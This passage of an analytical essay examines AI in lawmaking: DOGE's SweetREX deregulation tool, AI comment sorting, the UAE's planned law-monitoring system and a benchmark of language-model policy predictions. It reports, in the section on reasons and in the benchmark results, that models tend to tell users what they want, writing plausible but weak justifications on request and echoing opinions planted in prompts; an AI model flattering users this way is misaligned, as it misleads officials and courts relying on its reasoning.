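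The savings figures also come from the agencies themselves. *Youngkin unleashes cutting-edge AI technology* (Creitz, 2025) quotes a statement that each agency is asked to calculate its own savings from any action. An agency with a target to meet has a reason to overestimate them. No independent evaluation of the pilot seems to have appeared, and Youngkin's term ended six months after the pilot began.

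A count of requirements also gives them all equal weight, so removing a duplicate form would count as much as removing a smoke alarm test. The word "streamlined" is vague, since an agency could presumably count a requirement it had simplified but kept. The $24,000 measures only what builders no longer spend. Depending on which parts of the code changed, the owner might later spend some of it on heating or repairs.

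Ohio, which measured its cuts in words, began using AI to revise its administrative law in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jon Husted, then its lieutenant governor, claims that the project removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*. Words are an even worse measure than requirements, because a list of obsolete office addresses can fill pages while a ban on pouring solvents into a river takes up one line. Still, the total is small enough to check. At 250 words a minute, one person could read everything Ohio deleted in just under four working weeks, although judging it would take much longer.

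### The federal delete list

The most ambitious plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led until May 2025. The Washington Post obtained a DOGE presentation dated 1 July 2025 about an AI tool for choosing regulations to remove. DOGE estimated that about 100,000 of some 200,000 federal regulations could be removed, mostly based on the tool's assessment with some feedback from staff, according to extracts in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* reports that DOGE wanted agencies to finish their lists of regulations to remove by 1 September and thought each could do so in under four weeks.

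If staff spent ten minutes on each of those 100,000 regulations, about 100 people could finish in four weeks, which is feasible for a government. But ten minutes is barely enough to read a technical rule and the statute behind it. If staff spent a day on each, finishing in four weeks would take 5,000 people.

The presentation used the Department of Housing and Urban Development as a case study and claimed that the tool had completed decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation. A department employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors, including when it judged that a regulation went beyond its statute. The department responded that it did not intend to replace staff expertise, according to The Daily Beast.

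Documents released later describe how the review would use SweetREX, a tool named after DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. The tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made elimination "the default case", and employees who disagreed had to write their reasons in a spreadsheet, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*.

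The default for unexamined sections matters most when staff are short of time. Suppose the tool recommends deleting 500 sections, 50 of which are useful, and staff can examine only 100. If the default is to delete, the department will on average propose deleting 40 useful sections that nobody examined. If the default is to keep, it will retain those 40 along with 360 useless ones. Deleting by default is worse if the useful rules prevent fires and the useless ones only require a form each year. It may be better if the useful rules achieve little and the useless ones make homes much more expensive. The tool's designers made that choice for the staff when they set the default.

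They had also chosen the tool's criteria. It looked for rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or used race-based classifications, according to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). Almost every safety rule costs a company something, so a tool that searches for costs will flag many of them. It would also have to estimate what each rule achieves to identify good candidates for cutting.

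It is unclear whether the housing department changed any rule because of SweetREX. The department's public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool.

### Sorting public comments

Agencies have more experience using AI to sort comments. Coglianese recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, clip them out and sort them by hand. Lee reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that the Transportation Department now uses AI that works through several steps on its own to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

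Sentiment is a poor guide to what an agency needs from public comments. The agency has to answer significant arguments, and 50,000 identical letters may contain only one, while a single engineer may point out that a rule would make operators run a pump at an unsafe pressure. A program that labels the engineer's comment "opposed" classifies it correctly but omits the most useful prediction in the comments.

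The time savings may also be smaller than promised. DOGE estimated that SweetREX would cut the time needed to review more than 100,000 comments from 36 hours to 2.4. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even on rules the department wanted quickly. If DOGE underestimated how long careful reading takes, its tool may be skipping some of that reading.

Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, suggests that an agency could test a model by having it summarise the comments on an old rule and comparing the summary with what its own staff found at the time. Calo told McQue he worries that AI-written comments will bury those from people a rule really affects, in which case agencies may need such help more in future.

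### What a deleted rule was preventing

A rule's text states what people must do but often omits what would happen if they stopped, and a tool that compares texts cannot find consequences the text omits. None of the federal or state deletions described above has a published study of its effects, so the two examples below are hypothetical.

Virginia requires trainee barbers and cosmetologists to complete a 1,000-hour course. Bull suggested that another state might manage with 800 hours. If Virginia cut its requirement to match, the primary effect would be that students finish 200 hours sooner, which is five weeks of full-time work, worth $3,000 to somebody who earns $15 an hour. As a secondary effect, more people might train, and haircuts might become cheaper. Schools would also have to choose what to leave out, and dropping hygiene would give a few customers an infection, whereas dropping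 some practice haircuts would give a few a bad haircut. Later, if barbers moved to a state that still requires 1,000 hours, it could refuse to recognise their Virginia licence.

The cut might still be a good idea. Occupational licensing often keeps people out of work for little benefit, and comparing states could help settle whether it does here. If customers in the 800-hour states suffer no more injuries, the extra five weeks probably protect nobody. Bull's heat map would show which states those are in minutes, but someone would then have to add their injury figures.

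Rules against rare disasters are harder to judge. Suppose a rule requires companies to inspect a certain pipeline valve, which costs them $1 million a year in total. Without the inspections, there would be a 5% chance each year of an explosion that does $50 million of damage. The rule is worth keeping, because it prevents an average of $2.5 million of damage a year. But because the inspections work, an AI tool that searched the records would find their yearly cost and no explosions to show that the rule is needed.

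If the agency deleted the rule, a later review would probably not reveal the mistake. The chance of no explosion is 0.95³, or about 86%, over the first three years and 60% over ten. After three years, an official could truthfully report that companies had saved $3 million and nothing had gone wrong. The agency would do better to monitor something that changes sooner, such as the share of valves with visible wear, and to restore the inspections if that share doubled. To measure this, it would have to keep inspecting a sample of valves, which would cost much less than inspecting all of them, but it has to plan for this before the deletion takes effect.

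A language model could also help if a user asks it what a rule might be preventing and what an inspector would notice first if the rule disappeared. But a tool whose instructions mention only costs and conflicts with statutes is not prompted to raise these questions. The experiments described later address how accurately models answer them.

### Reasons written after the decision

The best argument for these tools is that rules often get no review without them. Rules accumulate because repealing one takes about a year, and few officials have time to reread rules that cause no scandal. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* argues that AI is well suited to finding duplicate rules and rules that go beyond their statutes. This is persuasive for duplicates, since a reader can confirm one by comparing the two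 rules. Human-written impact assessments are not a perfect standard for comparison either, because officials may write them late or with too little detail to reveal a bad policy.

The danger grows when the same model also writes the reasons for a deletion. In *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, Skerry, who writes for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes unrestricted use of AI in rulemaking, describes SweetREX as a tool that could choose the rules to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule. Comments are unlikely to change the result if one model performs all these steps under an instruction to cut rules. Ascher warns that models tend to give users the answers they want, and will probably write "weak but colorable" arguments on request, ones just plausible enough to put before a court.

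The duty to give reasons works partly because bad decisions are hard to justify. Suppose half of all proposed deletions are sound, and that staff working by hand can write a convincing case for 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. The probability that a deletion with a convincing case is sound is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

If a model can write a convincing case for 95% of both kinds, the probability stays at 50%. The documents are more persuasive, but they don't help a reader tell the two kinds apart. Long before language models, agencies wrote justifications for decisions they had already made, but staff who struggled to write them sometimes told their superiors that the idea was bad. Dooling, a law professor and former federal regulatory official quoted by Ascher, warns that officials who don't do the writing can easily skip the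 thinking too.

Lauren McFerran, who directs the AFL-CIO labour federation's technology institute, told Government Executive that courts look for a rational connection between the evidence and the decision, and that there may be no one who knows what steps an advanced AI system took. Another post on Notice & Comment therefore proposes requiring at least some information on how a model was trained. But judges can't see how an official reasoned either. They normally judge the written reasons against the evidence, and they can do the same when a model drafted them. Training data would also reveal little about a particular rule. The prompt would reveal more, because "Assess whether this rule still serves a purpose" and "Justify repealing this rule" are very different requests.

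A Supreme Court case shows why such records matter. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the court rejected the Trump administration's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Department said the question would help enforce voting rights law, but internal records showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question first and then looked for another department to request it. The court called the stated reason contrived, but it might have accepted that reason without the records.

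The equivalent records for an AI-written rule could disappear. The Transportation Department's policy is to destroy prompts and outputs automatically after seven days. Employees must first archive any official records, but to do so they must recognise within a week that a prompt might matter in a lawsuit a year later. The housing department has withheld more than 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI, partly on the grounds that prompts are privileged as internal deliberation, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Elliott (2026), in *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won't Say How*, reports that one of the grounds was a privilege that doesn't exist. The title of one withheld file began "GPT defined Econ Analysis approach", so a model may have helped decide how to count the costs and benefits.

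Ascher proposes that officials who review a model's text also see the prompts, and that the prompts ask for objections before a conclusion. He would also have agencies generate no more text than their staff can properly check. An agency could go further and ask the model, before anyone decides, for the best case for keeping a rule and the best case for deleting it. If both sound equally good, staff know they still need evidence, such as the number of worn valves.

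## The United Arab Emirates' plan to monitor laws and propose amendments with AI

Virginia's pilot scanned the state's rules for things to cut. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies on the Persian Gulf, wants an AI system that would continuously monitor what each law does after it takes effect and propose changes, which is the fourth degree of delegation described at the start. The government was still developing the system in late November 2026, so there are no results to judge yet. But any system of this kind has to work in roughly the same way, so some of its likely failures can be worked out in advance.

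### What the government promised

On 14 April 2025 the UAE Cabinet approved a new Regulatory Intelligence Office. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said the office would bring together all federal and local laws and use AI to connect them with court rulings, government procedures and public services. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, he also promised the system would track the laws' daily impact on people and the economy and regularly suggest updates. The Cabinet expected it to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%.

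A month later, the Cabinet's General Secretariat presented the plan to more than 120 officials and experts. UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) describes the plan as a response to officials' struggle to keep regulations up to date as they multiply and sometimes overlap. The system would simulate a law's impact before the government issued it and measure the impact in real time afterwards. It would also enforce some rules automatically through direct links to government databases.

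In January 2026, the UAE government published a white paper at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The paper proposes a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's laws and how they operate, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The system would suggest amendments and simulate their effects. The law firm Pinsent Masons writes in *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* that it would also monitor new laws against defined metrics, and that policymakers could respond with guidance or "local adjustments" to the law. The government wrote the paper with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC, which is also helping to design the system, so the paper is not independent evidence that the plan will work.

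### What exists so far

Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, gave an update on the system at a Dubai conference in November 2026. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that the government hopes to make it available in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists. *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, also refers to the system's "ongoing development". The 70% figure was still a target at that point, nineteen months after the first announcement.

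Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. تشريعات وقرارات استباقية ترسخ نموذجاً متقدماً لإدارة التحولات* (2026) reviews several recent UAE laws, including a minimum age of 15 for social media and a rule that drug companies must appoint more than one agent for each medical product. The article does not attribute any of them to the AI system. An earlier reform programme had updated 90% of federal legislation by January 2026, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). The government can evidently rewrite laws in bulk without the new system, so a fair test of the system would compare its pace with that of the earlier programme.

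Some institutions that could support the plan already exist or have been approved. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* reports that in June 2026 the prime minister approved a new authority whose tasks include improving government data and helping agencies share it. Dubai's legislation committee already forecasts the effects of the emirate's laws and follows them up afterwards. In Al Bayan's *أحمد بن مسحار*, the committee's secretary-general, Ahmed bin Meshar, described this as the committee's own method and did not attribute it to AI.

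The committee also requires agencies that want a new law to show why they need it, consider alternatives and consult the people it would affect. As with the US Transportation Department's 30-day target, faster drafting would save little of the time these steps take. Sanders and Schneier, writing on Schneier on Security, point out that even a small monarchic elite takes much longer to agree on a law's content than to draft it. A 70% cut would therefore probably require shortening consultation and negotiation too. According to Pinsent Masons, the white paper ranks "legislative coherence and clarity" above "faster law". That is the better priority, but it is hard to reconcile with the 70% cut the Cabinet advertises.

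### The monitoring loop

*Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (Al Ahdal, 2025) describes lawmaking under the plan as a cycle that measures a law's impact and recommends periodic updates. Any such cycle has to repeat six steps. The table applies them to the rule on medical agents, using an invented indicator and amendment.

| Step | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an indicator | Share of medicines out of stock in pharmacies | Political judgement about the law's purpose; a language model can suggest candidates |
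| Gather data | Pharmacies' daily stock records | Databases and auditors; a language model can sort written complaints |
| Estimate the law's effect | Compare shortages with those expected without the rule | Statistics and a comparison group |
| Propose an amendment | Require a product's agents to have different owners | A language model can draft the clause and the reasons |
| Get approval | The Cabinet accepts, changes or rejects the clause | Political judgement |
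| Measure again | Check shortages once the amendment has had time to work | Statistics, and a decision about how long to wait |

The first step determines what counts as success. The UAE wants the agents rule to break monopolies and keep medicines available. If prices fell while shortages grew, the rule would be a success judged by prices and a failure judged by shortages. A model can identify the conflict, but somebody with authority has to decide which result matters more.

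The third step is the hardest to automate. Suppose the share of medicines out of stock falls by 3 percentage points in the year after the rule starts, but by 2 points in a similar country without the rule. The rule then probably accounts for only 1 point. A live dashboard would show the full 3 points, however often it was updated.

A language model can write and run the code for this comparison, but it cannot create a missing comparison group. The UAE could create one with the staggered start described earlier, beginning in a single emirate. It already has a programme, RegLab, for testing new technologies that existing rules block or do not cover. According to Al Bayan, self-driving vehicles began commercial operation after tests there, and officials are preparing a Cabinet decision to regulate them. WAM reports that Al Hammadi also called for practical trials of legislative options before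 adoption. Such trials would probably improve the system's estimates more than faster data would.

Automatic enforcement makes the effect of a law's new wording harder to estimate. If new wording and stricter enforcement begin on the same day, researchers cannot tell from the data which of them changed people's behaviour. Automatic enforcement also spreads mistakes faster. In Kingsland, software linked to the ordinance could have billed every owner for the disputed $25 fee a second time overnight, whereas a clerk asked to collect it again might have questioned it.

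Approval can also become a bottleneck. Suppose the system monitors 1,000 laws, and each has a 7% chance of a false alarm per year, as calculated for one of the San Francisco thresholds. Officials would receive about 70 needless proposals a year, or about 840 if the system checked every month with the same chance of error each time. Reviewing 840 proposals properly, at two working days each, would occupy seven or eight people full time, and they would soon be tempted to approve proposals without reading them.

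### How delays cause over-correction

The sixth step, measuring again, can go wrong even when the data are perfect. Suppose a law requires importers to keep a reserve of an essential medicine. The reserve stands at 60 days' supply and the target is 100. Each unit of strictness added to the law raises the reserve by 10 days' supply, but the increase takes two reviews to appear because manufacturers need time to fill the orders. At every review, the system changes the law by enough to close the measured gap.

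| Review | Reserve (days) | Gap to target | Change in strictness | Total units added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | +4 | 4 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | +4 | 8 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 140 | −40 | −4 | 4 |
| 5 | 140 | −40 | −4 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 60 | 40 | +4 | 4 |

At the second review, the first four units have not had time to work, so the system adds four more. At the third, the reserve is exactly on target, but another 40 days' supply is already on order. By the fourth, medicines are going out of date in warehouses. The system then makes the same mistake in reverse. By the seventh review the reserve is back at 60, and the cycle would repeat forever without a change of method.

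The simplest remedy is to wait. If the system added four units at the first review and nothing at the second, the reserve would reach 100 at the third and stay there. A system that acted at every review could get the same result by counting the units that have not yet taken effect. But both methods depend on knowing the delay. If the delay were really three reviews and the system waited for only two, the reserve would still be at 60 at the third review, and the system would add another four units, eventually bringing the reserve to 140.

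Smaller steps are slower but leave more room for error. A system that closed a quarter of the gap each time would move the reserve from 60 to 70, 80, 87.5 and 92.5 by the sixth review, then approach 100 without passing it. If the delay turned out to be three reviews, the reserve would peak at only about 106. Closing half the gap each time would reach the target by the fourth review and then overshoot to 110. That may be the better choice if patients die when the medicine runs out, since the downside is some expired stock.

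More frequent reviews can make matters worse. Suppose the reviews in the table take place every six months, so the delay is a year. If the system reviewed the law monthly by the same method, it would add four units twelve times before any effect appeared, and the reserve would eventually reach 540 days, though someone would presumably intervene before then. The UAE's daily tracking is safe only if officials time amendments to each law according to how long its effects take to appear. For San Francisco's rent control, whose effect on tenants peaked six to ten years after the vote, they would have to wait years between amendments.

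People would also adapt to a law that kept changing. Marie Chowdhry of Pinsent Masons expects businesses in the UAE to face faster regulatory shifts under the plan. An importer who had watched the reserve rule tighten and loosen might postpone building a warehouse until the rule looked settled. The next tightening would then take longer to work, and a system that relied on the old delay would over-correct again. Such mistakes would do less harm in simulated legislatures that amend their own rules, which are discussed later.

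### Gaming, and harms that no indicator records

Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, processing applications for trade licences and issuing them. She said that the faster procedure must also treat applicants fairly. If the government judged the procedure by the average time between a complete application and a decision, an office could improve its average without working faster. It could declare more applications incomplete, so that the measured time would start only after the applicant sent another form. Similarly, under the rule on medical agents, a drug company could appoint two agents that belong to the same family. An indicator that counted agents would then show full compliance even though competition had not increased.

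Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded or punished according to it. English ambulance services are a well-documented example. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, describes their target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Recorded response times improved considerably after the government began publicly rating services on this target. But inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some times to bring them under eight minutes, and services did not all start the clock at the same moment.

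Gaming is a reason to have someone outside the service check a random sample of cases, but not to stop measuring, since the target probably did make some ambulances faster. In the licence example, an auditor could phone fifty applicants and ask when they first applied. A language model could also list ways to improve the number without improving the service, before officials choose an indicator. This is like searching for tax loopholes, except that the model looks for weaknesses in the measurement instead of the law.

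Other harms never enter the data, even if everyone is honest. Under the minimum age for social media, officials can count the accounts that platforms close, but they would not learn from that count that a 14-year-old had lost touch with an online support group or had moved to an obscure site with fewer protections.

The planned link to court rulings may be the most useful part of the UAE's design, because a language model can read thousands of judgments and complaints and report recurring problems that no existing indicator tracks. Al Hammadi also said that licence applicants must be able to find out who is responsible for a decision and contest it if it is wrong or biased. Appeals would protect applicants and give the system feedback on its mistakes.

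But a model can read only the complaints people make. Most of the UAE's residents are foreigners, and many need an employer or another sponsor to stay in the country. A worker who fears losing his visa may not complain, and if he leaves, he disappears from the records. The plan also includes data on public sentiment. Sanders and Schneier note that Freedom House, an American organisation that assesses countries' freedoms, rates the UAE poorly on civil liberties. Where people expect trouble for criticising the government, an unpopular law can look popular, and the data would give the system no basis for proposing a change.

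### Consent and accountability

Sanders and Schneier think the UAE's plan is "not necessarily terrible". They point out that people make mistakes in laws too, and that a single typo in a 900-page law nearly brought down the US health care reforms before the Supreme Court excused it in 2015. People in undemocratic states already live under arbitrary laws, whoever drafts them. Sanders and Schneier are most interested in the promised "interactive platforms" where the public could comment on legislation. Dubai already has a website where residents can suggest laws and discuss drafts, as Ahmed bin Meshar told Al Bayan. A model could help officials there read every comment instead of a sample.

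They worry most that the system would give the UAE's hereditary rulers new means to write and enforce their preferred policies, and make those policies look objective. It could also hide favours like the microlegislation described earlier by writing separate rules for thousands of special cases.

A further objection is that residents have not consented to laws made this way. On a common view, people should obey laws partly because they had some say in them, or can at least remove the lawmakers. The UAE does not hold direct elections for its legislators, and its foreign residents cannot vote at all. Adjusting the law in response to how residents behave may serve their interests, but it does not give them a say. A high compliance rate does not show consent either, because residents may comply only because software enforces the rules.

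The government says people will stay in charge. Al Hammadi said in Davos that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet. Under that principle a person would sign each amendment, but accountability also requires someone who can demand reasons from the signer and reverse the decision. In Estonia, an opposition politician reportedly found the gambling tax error, and parliament corrected it. The UAE has no political parties, so it is less clear who would be independent enough to find such an error and powerful enough to make the government respond.

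These objections have different sources. The lack of consent is mainly an objection to the political system, because it would remain if civil servants had written the same amendment but would not apply, or would apply much less, if an elected parliament used the same AI system. Invented citations and persuasive but empty reasons come from the language model and would be a problem in any parliament that used one. Over-correction and gaming come from the monitoring loop and would be a problem even in a democracy that ran the loop entirely with human staff.

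Some objections to the plan depend on both the AI and the country's politics. A ruler who wants to regulate daily life in detail normally needs many officials to draft the rules, watch people and enforce compliance. Some of those officials will object, delay or quietly make exceptions. An AI system that takes over most of their work removes that resistance, which makes weak scrutiny by elected representatives more dangerous. Sanders and Schneier's reminder that bad laws long predate AI is least reassuring here.

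Elections do not guarantee scrutiny either. Kingsland's elected council approved the disputed registration fee, but people there could object in public, and the council repealed its data centre ordinance. Without changing its constitution, the UAE could publish every proposed amendment before the Cabinet decides on it, along with the indicator, the estimated effect and the comparison behind the estimate, so that outside researchers could check the numbers. Residents would still be unable to reject the amendment, but they could see what effect the Cabinet expected when approving it.

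## A test of direct-effect predictions on forty past policies

The UAE wants a system that simulates a law's impact before the government issues it. Language models can help with that only if they can predict which way a law will change people's behavior. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 past policies whose effects researchers had already measured, and 79.6% of the answers were right. That figure is less promising than it sounds because it mixes very easy questions with harder ones, and the models' training text probably included accounts of the results.

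### What the models had to answer

Yanjie He, an independent researcher, picked policies from 11 countries, including Australia's gun buyback, California's tobacco controls and China's one-child policy. For each policy, at least one peer-reviewed study had established the direction of an effect through a randomised trial or a comparison like the one in San Francisco.

Fourteen of the questions are yes-or-no, such as whether a rise in the minimum wage reduced employment. The other 26 ask what would have happened to an outcome without the policy, and the model must choose "increase", "decrease" or "no significant change".

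Each model received every question in five versions. The first was the plain question, and the second added an instruction to answer as an experienced econometrician. The third and fourth called for reasoning before the answer, one step by step and the other in a set template. The fifth included a claim that some analysts thought the policy had made no difference. Repeating each version ten times gave 40 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 8,000 answers.

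On the yes-or-no questions, 98.7% of the answers were right. This is little evidence of predictive skill, because the correct answer to all fourteen was "no" and always answering "no" would have scored 100%. On the three-way questions, accuracy fell to 69.3%. Random guessing would score 33%, but the correct answer was never "no significant change", and always choosing "decrease" would have scored 54%. GPT-4.1 scored slightly below that.

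| Questions | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 67.6% | 74.7% | 79.8% | 96.3% |
| 26 three-way | 51.7% | 61.7% | 69.6% | 94.3% |
| 8 counter-intuitive three-way | 43.2% | 64.8% | 73.5% | 94.5% |

The choice of model therefore matters a lot. The test took place in May 2026, and models newer than the four tested are now available, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.

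The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the model.

| Prompt | 26 three-way questions | 8 counter-intuitive three-way questions |
|---|---|---|
| Set template for reasoning | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Step by step | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Plain question | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| "Experienced econometrician" | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| "Some analysts" saw no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% |

Telling a model to be an expert, which is common advice, made the answers worse here, mostly because the models answered "no significant change" more often. The claim about analysts harmed the answers even more. An official who mentions in a prompt that colleagues expect no effect on rents may get that opinion back, which fits Ascher's warning that models tend to give users the answers they want.

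### The daycare fine

One of the two hardest questions concerned daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini tested whether a fine would stop parents from coming late. Six private centres introduced one and four others served as a comparison (Fines and Fees Justice Center, *A Fine Is A Price*). In a 1998 draft of the paper, the economists report that they counted late parents for four weeks and then had the centres charge the fine for twelve.

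Lateness went up after the centres introduced the fine. According to a summary by the Israeli firm Zviran, the fine was 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late, and late pickups about doubled, from about eight a week at each centre. Lateness did not fall when the centres dropped the fine.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) summarise the usual explanation, which is that the fine worked like a price. Parents could now buy the teacher's extra time, and this crowded out their earlier social reasons for being punctual. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that a penalty can give people new information. A parent who had vaguely feared losing the daycare place might conclude from a 10-shekel fine that nothing worse would happen. Either explanation could account for lateness staying high after the fine ended, since parents would not forget what they had learned.

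A fine backfires when it is smaller than the guilt it removes. In an invented example, suppose parents feel guilt worth 15 shekels about being late, and come late only when the extra time is worth more than that. If a fine of 10 shekels reduces the guilt to 3, the fine and the remaining guilt total 13 shekels, and more parents will come late. A fine of 50 shekels would raise the total to 53, and fewer would. A forecaster who knows only that fines deter, or only that they backfire, will be wrong about one of the two amounts. The British drafter who worried that a large company might simply pay the £2,000 penalty had noticed a similar problem.

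The daycare question asked how parents' lateness would have changed without the fine, and the models answered it correctly 39% of the time. The benchmark's expected answer was "decrease", because fewer parents would have come late without the fine. The natural mistake is to assume that the fine deterred parents and answer that lateness would have increased.

However, a model could recall the study well and still get this wrong. If it described the fine's effect instead of what would have happened without the fine, it would answer "increase". If it took the question to be about change over time, it would answer "no significant change", because without a fine parents would presumably have kept arriving late about as often as before. This second reading is reasonable, but the benchmark marks the answer as an error. Yanjie He does not report how many of the wrong answers on this case were of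 each kind, so the 39% may understate how well the models recalled the study.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) notes that the data from the original experiment contained only weekly averages for each centre. Those averages cannot show whether the same parents came late more often or other parents started coming late too. A drafter would want to know which happened, because a higher fine for repeat offenders would make more sense in the first case than in the second.

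### Is intuition to blame?

Yanjie He concludes that models fail when a result contradicts intuition, and that step-by-step reasoning only partly solves this. The main evidence is that step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious three-way questions but by 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones.

Across all five prompts, though, the models correctly answered 68.2% of the obvious questions and 69% of the counter-intuitive ones. If intuition were the main obstacle, they should have done much better on the obvious ones. It is strange that such capable models failed almost a third of the time on questions as obvious as whether California's tobacco controls worked.

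Confusion about the wording could explain this. A model may answer "decrease" because the controls reduced smoking, when the benchmark's correct answer is what would have happened without them. When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". Yanjie He attributes these reversals to intuition, but at most a third of those questions were counter-intuitive, and on the obvious ones intuition would have led to the right answer.

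Reasoning step by step may have helped so much because it lets a model work out what the question means. The reported averages imply that it raised accuracy on obvious questions from roughly 70% to at least 96%. Accuracy on counter-intuitive questions rose from 70% to 83.8%. The gap that appeared once the models reasoned first is the best support for the paper's claim.

But that gap comes from only eight counter-intuitive policies. Two of them were much harder than the rest: the daycare fine, and US laws that let people carry concealed handguns, on which the models were right 38% of the time. Average accuracy on the other six is about 79%, higher than on the obvious questions. The 8,000 answers do not help much, because repeating a question mostly produced the same mistakes. Taking the majority answer from each set of ten raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive three-way questions only from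 69% to 71.9%.

The paper also uses a regression to argue that intuitiveness matters more than the model or the prompt:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = X_{ij}\beta + u_j$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that answer *i* about policy *j* is right. $X_{ij}$ records the model, the prompt and whether the policy is obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. The term $u_j$ represents whatever else makes policy *j* easier or harder. Its variance is 6.706, and the standard variance for the remaining randomness is 3.290. Differences between policies therefore make up 6.706 / (6.706 + 3.290), or 67%, of the variation that $X_{ij}$ does not explain.

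Because $X_{ij}$ already contains the intuitiveness category, the 67% measures how much policies differ for other reasons, which might include ambiguous wording or a disputed result. It therefore does not show that intuitiveness dominates.

The category is also uncertain, because a result that surprises a doctor may seem obvious to an economist. Yanjie He assigned the category and then asked three people, with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine, to predict the direction of each effect. They got 26, 25 and 25 of the 40 right, and their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

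Finally, GPT-5.2 did as well on counter-intuitive questions as on the three-way questions as a whole. The paper calls the difficulty a "fundamental limitation" of current models, but one of its four models does not seem to have it. Asking the same questions without the word "not" ("Did the fine make more or fewer parents late?") would help settle the matter. If accuracy on the obvious questions rose to nearly 100%, that would mean the wording had caused most of the mistakes.

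### Remembering a result and forecasting one

Yanjie He deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in the models' training text. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can recall and apply a known result, so a high score doesn't show that the model can predict unknown ones. It would also be unfair to conclude that the models beat the three annotators, because the annotators had to answer without looking anything up.

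The paper argues that the models did not rely mainly on memory, because they did no better on studies with more citations. But all 40 studies were well known, so comparing the most famous with the slightly less famous reveals little about how well a model would predict the effects of a policy that nobody has studied.

Recalling past cases is still useful in drafting. If a council plans a small fine for late pickup at its after-school clubs, a model that mentions Haifa gives good advice. But if the fine is twenty times larger, or parents already pay by the hour, the Haifa result could mislead, and the model has to judge which features of that case carry over. Even a model that does this well for one effect could go wrong over a chain of several, like San Francisco's, because errors compound.

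Testers can make memorisation less likely by using recent results. For *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 744 published studies of real policies and set aside 74 that appeared in 2025. This precaution is imperfect because economists often circulate drafts long before publication.

InterveneBench tests whether a model can plan a study to measure a policy's effect, not whether it can predict the effect. The model reads a description of the policy and writes a plan that includes the method, the comparison group and the other factors to control for. Lawmakers need the same skill when they write a monitoring plan. GPT-5.1, the best model working alone, scored 0.578 out of 1 for how closely its plans matched the published ones, and 49.3% for the choice of method.

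In 42 of the 74 recent studies, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in a group under the policy with changes in a group outside it. A program that always suggested this method would have matched 57% of the studies, more than GPT-5.1 did. A mismatch is not always a mistake, because researchers can often measure the same effect in several ways. Shi and colleagues also built a system that divides the planning among several agents, some of which write code and criticise the result. It raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665 but its score for choosing a method only to 51.5%.

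### Forecasts for a Chinese social network

*No Note Is an Island*, a study of fact-checking notes on Weibo, comes closer to forecasting because its models and 12 human forecasters saw no data from after each policy change. They predicted the direction of four outcomes: how many notes users submitted, how many people contributed, how many notes Weibo displayed, and how much readers engaged with them. The human forecasters knew Weibo's notes well and worked from the same materials as the models.

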